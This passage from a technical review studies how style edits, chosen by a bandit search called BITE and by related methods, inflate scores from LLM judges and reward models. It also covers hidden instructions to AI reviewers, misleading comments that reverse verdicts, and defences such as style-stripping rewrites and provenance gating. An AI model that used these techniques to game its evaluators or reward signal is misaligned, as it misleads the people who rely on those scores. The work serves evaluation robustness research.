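Length is harder to dismiss, because in the same analysis an answer one standard deviation longer won about 60% of the time. But longer answers on Arena often contain more information, whereas BITE's lengthening edit should add only redundancy. *Judging the Judges* tested filler and useful detail separately. When a longer version added mostly filler, three of the five judges tended to prefer it, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. When the shorter version was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length, all five chose the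 complete answer at least 88% of the time.

The same question applies to the single clarity rewrite, which accounted for about half of BITE's score gain. Yang and colleagues started with answers from capable models so that any gain would come from style rather than better quality. But those answers' average scores were only a little over 6 out of 9, which left room for real improvement. They didn't ask readers, so we can't tell how much of this half was deserved.

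### When surface changes create an apparent bias

A judge's verdict can change for reasons other than a preference for the new style. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation to 3,822 responses about stereotypes. Each response discussed two named people, and the judge had to decide which of them, if either, the response linked to the stereotype.

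With typos in roughly a quarter of the text, Llama-3.1-8B switched from a neutral verdict to choosing one person 240 times, and from choosing a person to a neutral verdict only twice. A study that used this judge on messy text would therefore overestimate how biased the text was. GPT-5.4 made 30 switches away from neutral and 24 towards it, a difference small enough to be chance. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole response to give a neutral verdict, but can choose a person based on a single surviving fragment.

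Errors of this kind matter for style tests because they don't average out. An edit that makes an answer harder to process could shift a judge's scores consistently in one direction, which would look like a style preference.

The study by Ryu and colleagues has the same gap as BITE's, since no people checked the results. Its noise rules never add, remove or reorder content words, which is a better safeguard than an instruction to a language model. But at the highest setting the name "Debra Reeves" became "dwbraaa reevse", and a reader might not be sure who that is.

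### A stricter protocol

A stricter test would remove the citation, popularity and irrelevant-detail edits, or report them separately as attacks that add content. A script could add emoji or bold type without changing the words. For the remaining edits, people would compare the original and edited answers without seeing the scores. They would first decide whether both make the same claims, then say which they would rather read and by how much.

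For the first step, testers can follow *Brittlebench* (2026), in which three experts decided whether each edited test question still had the same correct answer. GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. But a checker that approved every edit would also be right 94% of the time if 94% of the edits kept the meaning. Testers should therefore include some edits that deliberately change the meaning, as Kaliutau did, and measure how many the checker catches.

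Testers should compare the original and edited texts claim by claim, in both directions, to find claims the edit removed or added. Each claim should include its numbers and qualifiers. A language model with a checklist could do much of this work, but testers would need to know how often it rejects faithful rewrites. In Kaliutau's test, GLM with the checklist wrongly rejected about 10% of passages in which only a heading had changed.

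Older automatic tools don't look like a safe substitute. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) reports that appending empty sentences can raise the scores given by entailment classifiers, which estimate whether one text supports another. One classifier that Frias tried was little better than chance on new texts.

The next step is a control rewrite. Language models often fix typos or tidy sentences while making the change they were asked for, so comparing the edited answer with the original measures all of those changes together. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a second rewrite that removes the target feature again. If *y*⁺ is the answer with markdown added and *y*⁺⁻ is that version with the markdown removed, the estimated effect of markdown is

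$$R(y^{+}) - R(y^{+-}),$$

where *R* is the evaluator's score. Suppose the original has a score of 6, the markdown version 8 and the version with the markdown removed 7. The simple lift is two points, but markdown accounts for only one of them. The other point comes from changes that the helper made along the way.

Reber and colleagues proved that this method gives the right answer on average if the helper's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the target feature. Changing the length could break the first condition if the helper adds facts when it expands an answer and deletes facts when it shortens one, so the claim-by-claim check is still necessary.

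Testers should also confirm that the judge responds when the content changes, because a judge that gave every answer a 7 would pass a test that used only harmless rewrites. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) pairs harmless rewrites with others that make a good answer violate the grading criteria.

The results should list each edit's lift next to the share of its rewrites that kept the meaning. The final answers need a separate check. If people find no changes in meaning in 60 randomly chosen final answers, the true rate of changed answers is probably below 5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes about 300 answers with no changes.

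BITE and random choice should then run again with only the edits that passed. The bandit's small lead might shrink or disappear if it came from finding the citation or popularity edit sooner. It could also grow if the remaining edits differ more in how well they work on each judge.

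## Reward models: what fixed-edit tests show and when a bandit would help

Yang and colleagues ran BITE only against prompted language models, and there appears to be no published test of a style-edit bandit on a trained reward model. The nearest evidence comes from tests that apply a fixed list of edits and from other kinds of search. It suggests that reward models are also sensitive to style, but that anyone with a copy of the model can usually test the edits without a bandit.

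### What fixed edits do to reward models

RewardBench, a standard benchmark, pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer and checks whether a reward model scores the better one higher. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to these pairs and tested ten leading models. Seven of them give each answer a score, and three are language models that compare two answers. The transformations include fixed templates, natural noise such as paraphrases and typos, and edits designed for code, mathematics or safety questions. The table gives the accuracy of three models before and after six of the transformations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

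| Transformation | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B (compares answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters swapped for lookalikes | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Maths answer formats exchanged | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| "Bad" comments in both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
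| "Bad" comments in the better program, "good" in the worse | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

Some models are much more sensitive to the edits than others. Exchanging the formats of the two maths answers lowered Skywork-Reward's accuracy by 22 points and did not change InternLM2's. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations.

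Wu and colleagues usually changed both answers in the same way, reasoning that extra quotation marks, say, might deserve a slightly lower score but shouldn't change which answer is better. This is a sensible test of ranking, but it can hide the effect that BITE exploits. If a model gave two extra points to any answer with markdown, adding markdown to both answers wouldn't change its ranking accuracy, but a search that edited only one answer would gain two points. The last two rows of the table show how much this can matter. Comments that call both programs bad have little effect, but opposite comments reverse most of Skywork-Reward's choices. Because such comments are messages to the evaluator, they test how easily a model is misled more than which styles it prefers.

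The paraphrases are closer to BITE's edits. But a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand, so changes in meaning may explain part of the fall.

RM-Bench, another benchmark, has three versions of each right and wrong answer: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed in markdown. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used it to test a reward model they had trained from Gemma 2 9B. The model was right 87.6% of the time when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. In the last case, presentation outweighed correctness more often than not. Extra detail can be useful, so this isn't purely a style effect, but detail shouldn't make a wrong answer win.

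It's unclear whether reward models are more or less sensitive than prompted judges. Wu and colleagues found similar losses in models that score and models that compare. In robotics, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that models trained to give rewards were much more stable than general-purpose ones. One type of paraphrased instruction made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout change their verdict between success and failure on more than half of the recorded robot movements. The test changed the wording of the task but not the robot's behaviour, so its results may not apply to edited answers.

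### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also trained a more stable reward model. Their training data gave each response *y* to prompt *x* a human rating *s*, and they added a paraphrase *ỹ* of each response. Training then minimised the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The first term makes the score match the rating. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase, and α, set to 10, controls the penalty's strength.

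| Type of prompt | Original pairs, standard → new model | Transformed pairs, standard → new model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

The accuracy drop caused by transformations shrank by about half for both types of chat, but partly because the new model was less accurate on the original pairs. On safety prompts, the new model was less accurate on both the original and transformed pairs, so its smaller drop is not an improvement. Although the model had trained on paraphrases, the drop they caused shrank from 5.0 points to 1.4 for chat but only from 6.6 to 6.4 for difficult chat.

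A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the new and standard reward models each chose one. An LLM judge preferred the new model's choice in up to 59% of comparisons.

Later work that trained on specific style changes found similar partial gains. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how often reward models preferred the longer, vaguer or more jargon-filled of two answers. Training on examples of all three reduced the preference for length from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people, and the preference for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, compared with 20.9% for people. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and still found biases related to length, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and overconfidence. It also found a new bias towards the styles of particular language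 models.

### Searches that use the reward model

A fixed list can find only the weaknesses that its designers thought of. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, instead used the reward model's own scores to find its errors. Their method writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. A language model trained on people's preferences lists the most likely next tokens.
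2. The reward model scores the unfinished answer with each of these tokens added.
3. The method picks a token that gives a low score but still reads naturally, then repeats the process.

The result should be a good answer that the reward model underrates. To find bad answers that it overrates, Pathmanathan and Huang start with a language model trained on reversed preferences and pick tokens with high scores. They count a failure when the new good answer scores below the original bad answer, or the new bad answer scores above the original good answer.

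Random changes and rewrites based on a list of attributes also found bad answers that the reward model overrated, but they mostly failed to find good answers that it underrated. Pathmanathan and Huang then generated failure examples from the 5% of training pairs that the model ranked most confidently, and retrained the model with them. Adding padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings reduced the retrained model's accuracy less, on average, than a standard model's.

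This search is much freer than BITE's because it generates new answers instead of restyling an existing one. With ten candidate tokens at each step, it also needs 2,000 scores for a 200-token answer, compared with 26 for a BITE search.

Access to a reward model's weights allows a more direct search. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses gradients to measure how strongly the score depends on each token. GPT-4o then rewords only the most influential tokens, and the process repeats until the reward model reverses its preference. A bandit learns only from scores, so it does not use most of the information available from a locally run model.

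One result suggests that style edits may be a weak attack on reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports low success rates for attacks based on style and on word substitution, despite 50 attempts per prompt. A language model trained to attack, by contrast, succeeded against all three large reward models in the main test. But the attacks were meant to find answers that the reward model scored highly and people or other models did not. A good answer that gained points for its formatting wouldn't count as a success, though BITE would record it as one.

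The closest evidence on adaptive search comes from Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They had a language model suggest possible biases, test them and refine the suggestions. They found that a leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, often wrongly favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented content. They also give evidence that repeated refinement works better than making many suggestions of the same kind and keeping the best. This supports learning from scores when the list of possible edits is open-ended, but it is weaker evidence for doing so when choosing among eight fixed edits.

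### Trying every sequence of edits

A reward model usually needs much less computation per query than a prompted judge, which may generate hundreds of words before giving its score. If the reward model runs on the tester's own computer with fixed settings, the same text usually gets the same score each time, and queries use only computing time.

Eight kinds of edit give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences of three. Testing them all also produces the 8 answers with one edit and the 64 with two, so each question has 584 edited answers, and 400 questions require about 234,000 scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in a model's vocabulary as a response, about 256,000 for Gemma models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used the same approach. Full answers take longer to score than single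 tokens, but the number of scores isn't an obstacle.

Writing all 584 versions for a question takes a helper model more computation than writing the 25 that BITE needs. But the versions don't depend on the reward model, so a tester can generate them once and score them with every model under study. A bandit's choices depend on the scores, so it would have to generate new rewrites for each model. For 24 reward models, it would need 600 rewrites per question, more than the 584 in the fixed set.

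A tester who can't make 584 rewrites can try all eight edits on the original answer, keep the best result, try all eight on that, and repeat once more. This takes 24 rewrites, one fewer than BITE, and needs no bandit. Like BITE, it can miss a good sequence that starts with a weak edit.

Complete enumeration also has limits. The number of sequences grows from 4,096 with four edits to 32,768 with five. The helper's output also varies randomly, so one markdown rewrite may score well and another badly even when the reward model is perfectly consistent. As with a judge at temperature zero, the search still favours wording that happens to suit one model.

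### Linearity and the scale of the score

In many reward models, the last step is linear. If *h* is the vector of numbers in the last hidden layer, the reward is

$$r = w^{\top}h + b,$$

where *w* and *b* are fixed after training. An edit that changes the hidden vector from *h* to *h*′ therefore earns exactly *w*ᵀ(*h*′ − *h*).

This suits LinUCB less well than it appears to, because the search has to choose an edit before *h*′ exists, as it does with the linear directions inside judges. If markdown always moved the hidden vector by the same amount in the same direction, its gain would be the same for every answer, and a bandit wouldn't need a context. If the movement depended linearly on the starting vector, LinUCB could predict the gain from that vector, once the tester added a constant term. Real edits may not behave in either way, and BITE's context comes from a different network, so LinUCB's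 linear model may still be misspecified.

A more practical problem is that the size of a typical score change varies between reward models. BITE rewards an edit by the change in score from the parent answer, so it doesn't matter that Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, but the scale still matters. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which the reward model FsfairX preferred a wrong answer at −3.0312 to a correct one at −3.0468, a gap of about 0.016 points. If edits produced gains this small, BITE with an exploration weight of 1 would rotate through them. With the same weight, it would repeat its first successful edit on a model where edits gained several points.

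A tester should therefore rescale the weight for each model. One way is to score several ordinary answers to each of a few hundred prompts, find the typical score difference between two answers to the same prompt, and divide every reward by it. Benchmark accuracy can't provide this typical difference, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the rankings unchanged.

Continuous scores give a search more information than whole-number grades. They reflect small gains immediately and usually have no maximum like the 9 on BITE's scale. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find meaningless text that averaged 43.8 on a leading reward model, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers.

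### Finding and correcting the cause inside the model

A reward model's developer can also directly measure how much the model depends on style. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, do this by editing *w* and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They first train a small network to recognise chosen attributes, such as length and confidence, in the hidden layer. They train it on natural differences between answers and on rewrites made to raise or lower each attribute.

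Rewriting also introduces other changes, such as phrases the helper often uses, which could be mistaken for the attribute. A separate part of the training objective captures the changes that all the rewrites share, so that the network doesn't attribute them to length or confidence. *RATE* addresses the same problem with a double rewrite, which produces a second text for each answer.

For each attribute *a*, BiasReducer then calculates *C*ₐ, the covariance between the hidden vector and the network's measure of the attribute. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the edited weights are

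$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C_a}{C_a^{\top}C_a}\,C_a.$$

At λ = 1, the new score has no linear correlation with the measured attribute in the data used for the calculation. Removing all of that correlation could overcorrect, since longer answers are sometimes better. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on separate preference data within a set limit. For a new dataset, BiasReducer picks the attributes that affect its scores most, without knowing which answers people preferred.

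Combining several corrections raised the average accuracy of five reward models on three bias tests. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench and by 6.9 percentage points on JudgeBiasBench. On a set of human choices where style and preference conflict, it rose by 18.0 points, from about 33% to 51%, which is roughly what chance would give.

Results on the hard part alone can also make a correction look better than it is. Wang, Donoway and Murfet's method, which weights some training pairs more than others, gained 14.2 points on the hard part but lost 14.0 on the easy part, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. BiasReducer's main results don't include the easy part.

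Shinoda and colleagues changed less than 2% of a reward model's neurons. They found the neurons whose activity was most closely related to an answer's length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words repeated from the question. Whenever the model scored an answer, they replaced each of these neurons' values with that neuron's median, to estimate what the score would have been if the answers had been alike in these respects.

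The direct effect was small. When the better answer was the shorter one, FsfairX's accuracy rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, one reward model gained 1.9 points and FsfairX lost 0.8. The results were better when the edited models chose training data for other language models. The trained models' length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose in all four tests, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. An LLM judge decides those wins, so its preferences may have affected the result.

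Both methods need a list of attributes. *REWARDEXPLAINER* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest them. The model reads two answers with different rewards and describes features that might explain the gap. A second model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower-scoring answer's reward rises and the other's falls. He and colleagues use these results to train the first model further.

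This training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 25–40% to 38–48%, depending on the reward model and the explainer. More than half still failed, so an auditor should treat the explanations as ideas for edits to test. He and colleagues also used the explanations to create training data that reduced the reward models' biases.

### When a bandit is worth using

A bandit makes more sense when the tester can't run the reward model locally. A company may offer scores only through a paid service that limits requests, and without the weights the tester can't use gradients or hidden vectors. A bandit also makes more sense for generative reward models that write out an assessment before giving a score. These can be slow, and their scores may vary between runs, in which case the tester needs to score the same text repeatedly.

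Longer lists of edits also favour an adaptive search. With 100 kinds of edit, there are a million sequences of three, and trying each edit just once takes 100 rewrites. BITE's version of LinUCB would also do poorly, because it estimates each edit's effect separately and could try at most a quarter of them in 25 rounds. The bandit would need to use results from one edit to estimate the effects of similar ones, such as two ways of adding confidence, or start with estimates from earlier prompts.

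A bandit is probably most useful when it shares one policy across thousands of prompts, which could give it enough data to make use of context. A tester could instead try every edit on a sample of prompts and apply the best one everywhere, but that would miss any differences between topics.

Local reward models would also be good for measuring what a bandit adds. Once a tester has scored all 584 versions of each question, they can replay BITE, random choice, a fixed rotation and the 24-rewrite search on the same stored scores, thousands of times and with any exploration weight. They would also know the best possible score within three edits, so they could calculate how far each method fell short of it.

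## Defences and what they cost

BITE needs the judge to score 25 slightly different versions of the same text. The simplest defence is to refuse to provide those scores, but this works only if contestants can't run the judge themselves.

### Who can get repeated scores

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto publish their questions and judge prompts, so anyone who pays for the judge model can test as many edits as they like before submitting answers. A model trained with reinforcement learning also receives vast numbers of scores from the same reward model, whatever limits apply to outsiders.

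Conferences have given authors much less access. AAAI-26's AI reviews had no scores and came after submission, and ICLR's AI system in 2025 gave feedback on reviews, not papers. An author could still test edits privately on a different model, since part of the gain in Kaneko's tests carried over to another reviewer.

There appears to be no documented case of a score-guided style search against a judge in live use. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records. It cites public manuscripts containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, but its evidence that authors could repeatedly optimise a paper against a reviewer's feedback comes from controlled studies.

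The nearest thing to a live test is an attack on Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability, an option or a score. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, sent it benchmark questions through its public interface, so no real decision was at stake. Their attack, LEVER, adds outside comments that argue for a wrong answer without stating new facts. It overturned 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions, averaging about 14 queries per success. LEVER uses a UCB bandit to choose among four kinds of argument, but random choice did about as well, overturning 21 decisions on a set of 59 questions, compared with 21 to 24 in three runs with the bandit.

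### Subtracting the effect of style

Few researchers have studied how to protect LLM judges. The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues, which covers 45 studies selected from 863, has a category for defences that use judges but none for protecting them. Yang and colleagues tried several defences against BITE.

Style control tries to remove the part of a score that style explains. Yang and colleagues adapted a method developed for the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the judge's score from simple style features alone, such as an answer's length, headers and bold type. They then subtracted the predicted contribution of style from the score.

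The correction had little effect. In pointwise mode, BITE's lift stayed at about 2.2 points on AlpacaEval and fell from 2.4 to 2.2 on Arena-Hard. A non-linear version with 18 features gave almost the same results.

Yang and colleagues conclude that BITE exploits subtler biases than these features capture. They may be right, since counting words or headers can't detect a claim that earlier evaluators liked the answer. But the regression could also miss a simple preference, because it compares answers to different questions. If hard questions get longer answers and lower scores, length may seem to have no effect even if padding any one answer raises its score.

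The judge profiles in the same paper avoid this problem by comparing each version with its original, and they linked length to higher scores. A leaderboard could use such pairs to estimate the effects of style, then correct any answer's score. This correction would not remove gains from lucky scores, and it would lower the scores of answers that are long because the question requires it.

### Changing the judge's prompt at random

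Yang and colleagues also wrote three paraphrases of the judge's prompt and had the judge use one at random for each query. BITE's average lift fell 43%, from 3.11 to 1.77 points.

Random prompts make the judge noisier, but the effect of that noise on the bandit is far too small to explain the 1.34-point drop in BITE's pointwise lift. The bandit added at most 0.12 points to that lift in the main tests. Either the edits themselves gained less under the new prompts, or the noise made it harder for the candidate pool to keep the best versions. Testing random choice of edits under the same defence would help to separate these effects.

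Choosing one of the three judge prompts at random makes scoring less consistent for honest contestants, because two identical answers can get different scores depending on the prompt. Averaging over all three prompts would solve that but triple the number of judge calls. The paper doesn't report how random prompts affected the scores of unedited answers.

Detection worked poorly. A filter that caught ordinary prompt injections missed answers edited by BITE, and a second model that checked the judge's explanations for signs of style bias couldn't reliably tell edited answers from unedited ones.

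### Removing the style before judging

The most effective defence was to have a language model rewrite every answer to remove its style before the judge scored it. The table gives average scores before and after this rewriting.

| Benchmark and mode | Unedited answers | BITE's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, pointwise | 6.35 → 6.29 | 8.55 → 6.67 | 2.20 → 0.38 |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | −0.83 → −0.95 | 0.27 → −0.92 | 1.10 → 0.03 |
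| Arena-Hard, pointwise | 6.09 → 5.45 | 8.50 → 5.51 | 2.41 → 0.06 |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise | −1.00 → −1.14 | 0.55 → −1.07 | 1.55 → 0.07 |

Rewriting removed 83% of the pointwise gap on AlpacaEval and almost all of it on Arena-Hard. Corrected facts should usually survive rewriting, so this suggests that better content explains little of BITE's average lift. The judges may still have been right to reward the edits, because a rewriter that removes style may also remove clearer structure.

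Some of the drop probably comes from rescoring rather than the change in style, because the rewritten answers' new scores are free of the winner's curse. Scoring BITE's final answers again without rewriting them would show how much of the drop comes from rescoring alone.

The scores of individual answers also differed more than the averages suggest. After rewriting on Arena-Hard, the pointwise scores had a standard deviation of 2.84 points for unedited answers and 1.14 for BITE's. If both figures cover the same answers and judges, the difference between an answer's two scores must have a standard deviation of at least 1.70 points, although it averages only 0.06. Removing the style therefore didn't return every answer to its original score. Perhaps BITE's helper made improvements to some weak answers that survived the rewriting, while repeated rewriting damaged some strong ones.

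Yang and colleagues accept that rewriting can work in simple cases such as AlpacaEval, but object that it uses many tokens, can distort normal answers and hides legitimate differences in style. They think BITE remains a threat in paper review, benchmarking and data curation, where rewriting every input would be inappropriate.

The objection about cost is weak for chatbot benchmarks, since the defence rewrites each answer once while BITE rewrites it 25 times. Rewriting even a full paper may be affordable, since Baumann and colleagues spent about $0.25 per paper on their automated rewrites.

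Distortion is a more serious problem. Rewriting lowered the scores of unedited answers by only 0.06 points on AlpacaEval but by 0.64 on Arena-Hard. A uniform loss wouldn't change a ranking, but a rewriter may well harm some answers more than others, for example by removing formatting that makes code readable. The judges may also have overrated the original formatting, in which case the lower scores are more accurate. The paper doesn't compare the rankings with human ones before and after rewriting, which would help settle this.

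Yang and colleagues applied this defence to answers that BITE had already optimised against an undefended judge. They don't describe rerunning the search with rewards based on the rewritten answers. Such a search would probably drop emoji and markdown, which the rewriter removes, and favour edits that add content, such as an invented citation. The defence could then lead contestants to add false claims instead of harmless decoration.

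### Training the judge to ignore style

A developer can also train a judge to resist these edits. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases, including preferences for length, citations, attractive formatting and popular opinions. Each test starts with a better and a worse answer. For the style biases, a language model adds the favoured feature to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. The main measure is the share of correct choices that become wrong:

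$$\text{bias sensitivity} = \frac{\text{choices that were right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{choices that were right before the change}}.$$

Bias sensitivity ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging. A search can still raise the scores given by a judge with low sensitivity. BITE raised DeepSeek-R1's scores by 1.91 points, even though that judge's sensitivity was only 11.8%. However, a search can raise an answer's score without making it beat a better answer.

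Zhou and colleagues then trained judges and reward models with extra examples of bad answers that had a favoured feature. They trained the judges first on explanations written by GPT-4o, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices. The reward models learned to score the good answer above both the original bad answer and the new ones. All figures in the table are percentages. JudgeBench is a separate test of general judging ability.

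| Model and training | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, no training | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen judge, ordinary examples | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen judge, biased examples added | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen reward model, ordinary examples | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen reward model, biased examples added | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 58.3 |
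| Llama reward model, ordinary examples | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| Llama reward model, biased examples added | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 56.6 |

Compared with ordinary training, training on the biased examples reduced bias sensitivity by just under half for the judge and by more than 60% for the two reward models. It also lowered each model's JudgeBench score by 2.6 to 4.0 points. Results on three other general benchmarks were mixed, with the reward models improving on some.

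A model that ignored style should do about equally well on original and biased pairs, but all three trained models were five to seven points more accurate on the biased ones. They may have learned to treat a citation or a heading as evidence of a bad answer, because the added training examples put style features in bad answers. If so, writers who cite real sources would lose points. A simple check would be to add the same features to the better answers instead.

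Zhou and colleagues tested the trained judge only on fixed changes, not against a search that adapts to it. If training had made the judge give lower scores to text with headings, a search that can remove headings could exploit this.

### Training on what the search finds

Developers could also use BITE's high-scoring answers as training data, though no published study seems to have tried this with a judge. They would first have to rescore the answers, to discard those that scored high by chance, and check that the edits had kept the meaning. Otherwise the judge might learn to penalise a real improvement.

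Using more biased pairs can make a judge worse. When Zhou and colleagues used one biased pair for every four ordinary pairs, their judge's bias sensitivity was 10.8% and its accuracy on RMB, another general benchmark, was 60.7%. With equal numbers of each, sensitivity rose to 11.9% and accuracy fell to 53.2%.

Training also requires access to the judge's weights, as do methods that correct its activations or edit a reward model's last layer. These defences aren't available for benchmarks that use a commercial judge through an API.

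### Ignoring text from outsiders

The Provenance Gate, which Wang, Chi and Jiang designed to defend against LEVER, filters text by its source instead of its content. An application labels each comment's source as authorised or unauthorised. The gate removes the unauthorised comments, queries the model again and uses the new decision. This takes at most one extra query.

The gate blocked all 75 of LEVER's successful attacks on Jev. The gate's designers didn't test it against an adaptive search, because they proved that unauthorised comments can't affect its output. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

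LEVER ran adaptive tests on four simpler defences, such as telling the model to ignore outside opinions or putting markers around them. These defences blocked 41% to 57% of LEVER's earlier successes, but when LEVER searched again with each defence in place, its successes fell by only 24% to 38%. BITE's style-removal test also used old attacks, so it may overstate the protection too.

The gate can't protect a judge from BITE, because the contestant wrote the whole answer and removing it would leave nothing to judge. The gate suits cases where outsiders comment on a trusted record. Even there, a comment that points out a real mistake has no effect until an authorised person adopts it.

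### Fewer queries and coarser scores

A limit on queries would have to be very low to work. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, used AI reviews to guide changes to a paper's presentation, such as its abstract, related work and discussion, while keeping its experiments, equations and results fixed. In at most eight rounds, with several reviews per round, they raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and by at least one point on 75.1% of papers. They say such changes break no current conference policy. Their system also used the text of the reviews, so hiding the scores alone wouldn't stop it.

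If a platform banned queries entirely, a contestant could still make one general rewrite for clarity, which produced about half of BITE's score gain without any feedback. The ban would also stop honest authors from checking whether a revision had fixed a problem. The platform could instead block only near-copies, since BITE's final answers stay very similar to the originals, but this would also block an honest author who corrected one wrong number.

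Another option is to let contestants practise on one judge and use a different one for the final score. This should work well against searches whose gains transfer poorly, as BITE's did between most judges. But contestants couldn't check their final scores in advance, and the second judge would have its own biases.

Coarser scores hide small improvements from a search. BITE succeeded less often with pairwise verdicts than with numerical scores, but the bandit accounted for a larger share of the improvement. Coarse feedback therefore doesn't necessarily remove the bandit's advantage over random choice.

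Coarse scores also create more ties between honest contestants. A platform could avoid these ties by ranking answers on precise scores and showing contestants only rounded ones. But if the judge is noisy, a contestant could recover some of the lost detail by submitting the same answer many times and averaging the scores, unless the platform also limited queries.
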